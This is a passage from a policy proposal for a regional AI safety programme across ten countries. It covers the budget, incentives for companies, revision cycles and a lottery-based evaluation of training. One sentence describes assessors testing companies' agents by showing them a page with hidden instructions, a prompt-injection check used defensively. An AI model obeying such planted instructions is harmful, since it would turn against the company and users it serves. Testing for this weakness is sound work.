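Published proposals share many elements. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute as a continental hub for research, testing and training, with local task teams for particular problems. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose regional hubs, shared computing, a voluntary trust fund and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister also call for a trust fund, and for regulatory sandboxes that a small group of countries would pilot across borders. In *Advancing a Global Framework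 for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the World Internet Conference favours a system centred on the UN.

The ten-country programme could operate within any of these arrangements, but it doesn't have to wait for a global agreement. Camelli and de Mooij's plan needs two years of discussion and negotiation, while ten willing governments could start a baseline audit within months. A regional programme can't set rules for developers elsewhere, so it would still benefit from the common evaluation methods a global agreement might bring.

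Eswatini, one of Africa's smallest countries, has already started something similar. Its standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI safety and standards centre in October 2026. The centre plans to train auditors and regulators and to build a laboratory that takes account of African languages and conditions, though the laboratory is still only a proposal. The centre will offer certification only once it has validated methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation (allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*). This is a sensible order. The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the partners also want to develop shared assessment methods and rely less on foreign assessors.

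### A rough budget

| Item | Three-year cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 12 centre staff at $90,000 a year and six mentors at $70,000 | 4.5 |
| Three workshops for 200 people, at $1,500 per person each | 0.9 |
| Computing for tests and training | 1.5 |
| Four rounds of audits and tests for 72 organisations, at $3,500 each | 1.0 |
| Three regional exercises | 0.6 |
| Revision and translation | 0.6 |
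| Secure room and vetting | 0.9 |
| Total | 10.0 |

If the ten countries split the total equally, each would pay about $333,000 per year, though the richer ones should probably pay more. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of an AI safety institute at $10 million, which is about what the region would spend on all ten countries over three years.

Salaries are the least certain cost. Technology companies may offer the same specialists much more, and raising all 18 salaries by half would add $2.25 million. If money ran short, dropping the closed tier would save up to $0.9 million and remove the largest misuse risk.

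### Why companies would take part

Public procurement is the strongest incentive, because many of the companies want to sell to governments. From the third year, when every company will have had a chance to train, the ten governments would buy AI for hospitals, benefits and other sensitive services only from companies that had passed the practical tests in the previous 12 months. Suppose taking part costs a company $15,000 in staff time and a typical contract brings $60,000 in profit. The company gains on average if passing raises its chance of winning one such contract by more than 25 percentage points. A firm requirement would probably raise it that much, but a few extra points in the scoring of bids might not.

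Contracts can also require companies to share records after an incident, the kind of leverage Shamir and colleagues recommend. They should include a commitment to publish evaluations, made before anyone knows the results, so that a buyer can't suppress an embarrassing one. But somebody has to enforce these terms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's law on hiring algorithms published the required audit. They also report that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Those funders could put the same terms in their grants and loans.

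Access to computing is a smaller but useful reward. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Each adapting company that passed could get 500 chip-hours a year for testing and security work. At $3 an hour, this would cost $1,500 per company, or $90,000 for all sixty, which is within the computing budget. The organisers should not rely on free credits from a single AI company, and the region's tests should work with any model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn of this kind of dependence in a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, which they expect to lead many projects to build on one commercial model.

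Insurance would matter less at first. Insurers have few past claims to show how much safer a trained company is, so any discount would be partly guesswork. A 10% discount on a $20,000 premium would save only $2,000. Three years of test results and incident reports would give insurers better data.

Companies that sell abroad would also benefit if regulators recognised each other's tests. Ten separate tests at $10,000 each would cost $100,000, while one full test plus nine local-language checks at $1,000 each would cost $19,000. The World Internet Conference recommends starting with shared methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition. Regulators could begin recognising each other's tests once they agreed on at least 90% of verdicts when scoring the same transcripts.

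The centre would publish a dated result, such as "version 4.2 passed eight of ten tasks on 3 March", and name the two failed tasks. It would not issue a general safety certificate, because a pass could falsely reassure buyers. The result would expire after 12 months, or sooner if the company replaced the model. Some buyers would still look only for the word "passed", so procurement officers should have to explain in writing why the failed tasks do not matter for the product they want to buy.

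### Keeping the material current

The centre would revise test tasks and exercises every six months, course manuals every year and basic duties every three years. It would also send a short warning within two weeks of a serious incident anywhere in the region.

The two faster cycles follow from the pace of AI progress. Frontier training compute doubles every six months, so trainers using a two-year-old manual could face models trained with 16 times as much compute as those available when it was written. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, matching the two large developers' current models would take a ninth as much compute after two years. The centre would therefore move some material from the large developers' course to the adapting companies' course each year.

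Basic duties such as keeping logs and reporting incidents can change more slowly, and hasty revision has its own risks. Digital Watch reports that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo compared AI policy to deciding how far other aircraft should stay behind an A380, which took extensive research and testing. The centre would likewise try new tasks on a few volunteers before using them for scores. It would also keep three of the ten scored tasks secret and unchanged throughout the programme, so that it could tell whether companies had improved or the tasks had become easier.

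### Measuring the results

Mentors can't visit sixty companies at once, so a lottery would decide which thirty start first. The others would serve as a comparison group until their own training begins.

| Month | First 30 companies | Other 30 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Baseline audit | Baseline audit |
| 4–12 | Training | Waiting |
| 13 | Unannounced test | Unannounced test |
| 14–22 | No further training | Training |
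| 24 | Check one year after training | Unannounced test |
| 34 | Second check | Check one year after training |

The baseline audit has a document review and ten practical tasks worth ten points each. Auditors would immediately tell any company about a serious weakness, even if the company had to wait for training. For regulators, the document review could use the World Internet Conference's published criteria, and the practical part could use the flawed safety report.

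Companies would agree to later tests on unannounced dates. An assessor might report an invented flaw and time the reply, show a copy of the company's agent a page with hidden instructions, or ask to watch the company restore last month's model. Assessors would use isolated copies and never touch customers' systems.

The main result is the difference in scores between the two groups in month 13. If scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points across companies, comparing 30 companies with 30 others gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. The test needs a points scale because counting only passes and fails would widen that margin to about 25 percentage points.

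The organisers would set a target gain of 15 points before they began. A difference of less than five points would show failure, because the top of the range would then fall short of the target. A difference of eight points would be inconclusive, and one of 20 would be good evidence of a real gain. Engineers talk to each other and change jobs, so some of the training would reach the waiting companies and make the measured difference smaller. Assessors should ask those companies which materials they have used.

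Ten regulators and two large developers are too few for this kind of comparison. Assessors could instead check whether the regulators find more planted errors than before, and whether they contact customers directly in the next exercise. Any improvement would be weaker evidence that the programme works, because the regulators might have improved without it.

The later checks could reveal other failures. If companies' document scores rose by 30 points while their practical scores stayed flat, they would have learned to write policies without changing how they work. If the first group lost more than half its gain within a year, the centre should spend its money on refresher visits before recruiting more companies. A leak of closed-tier material could do more harm than all the training prevented, so the organisers should count any leak as a failure, whatever the scores.
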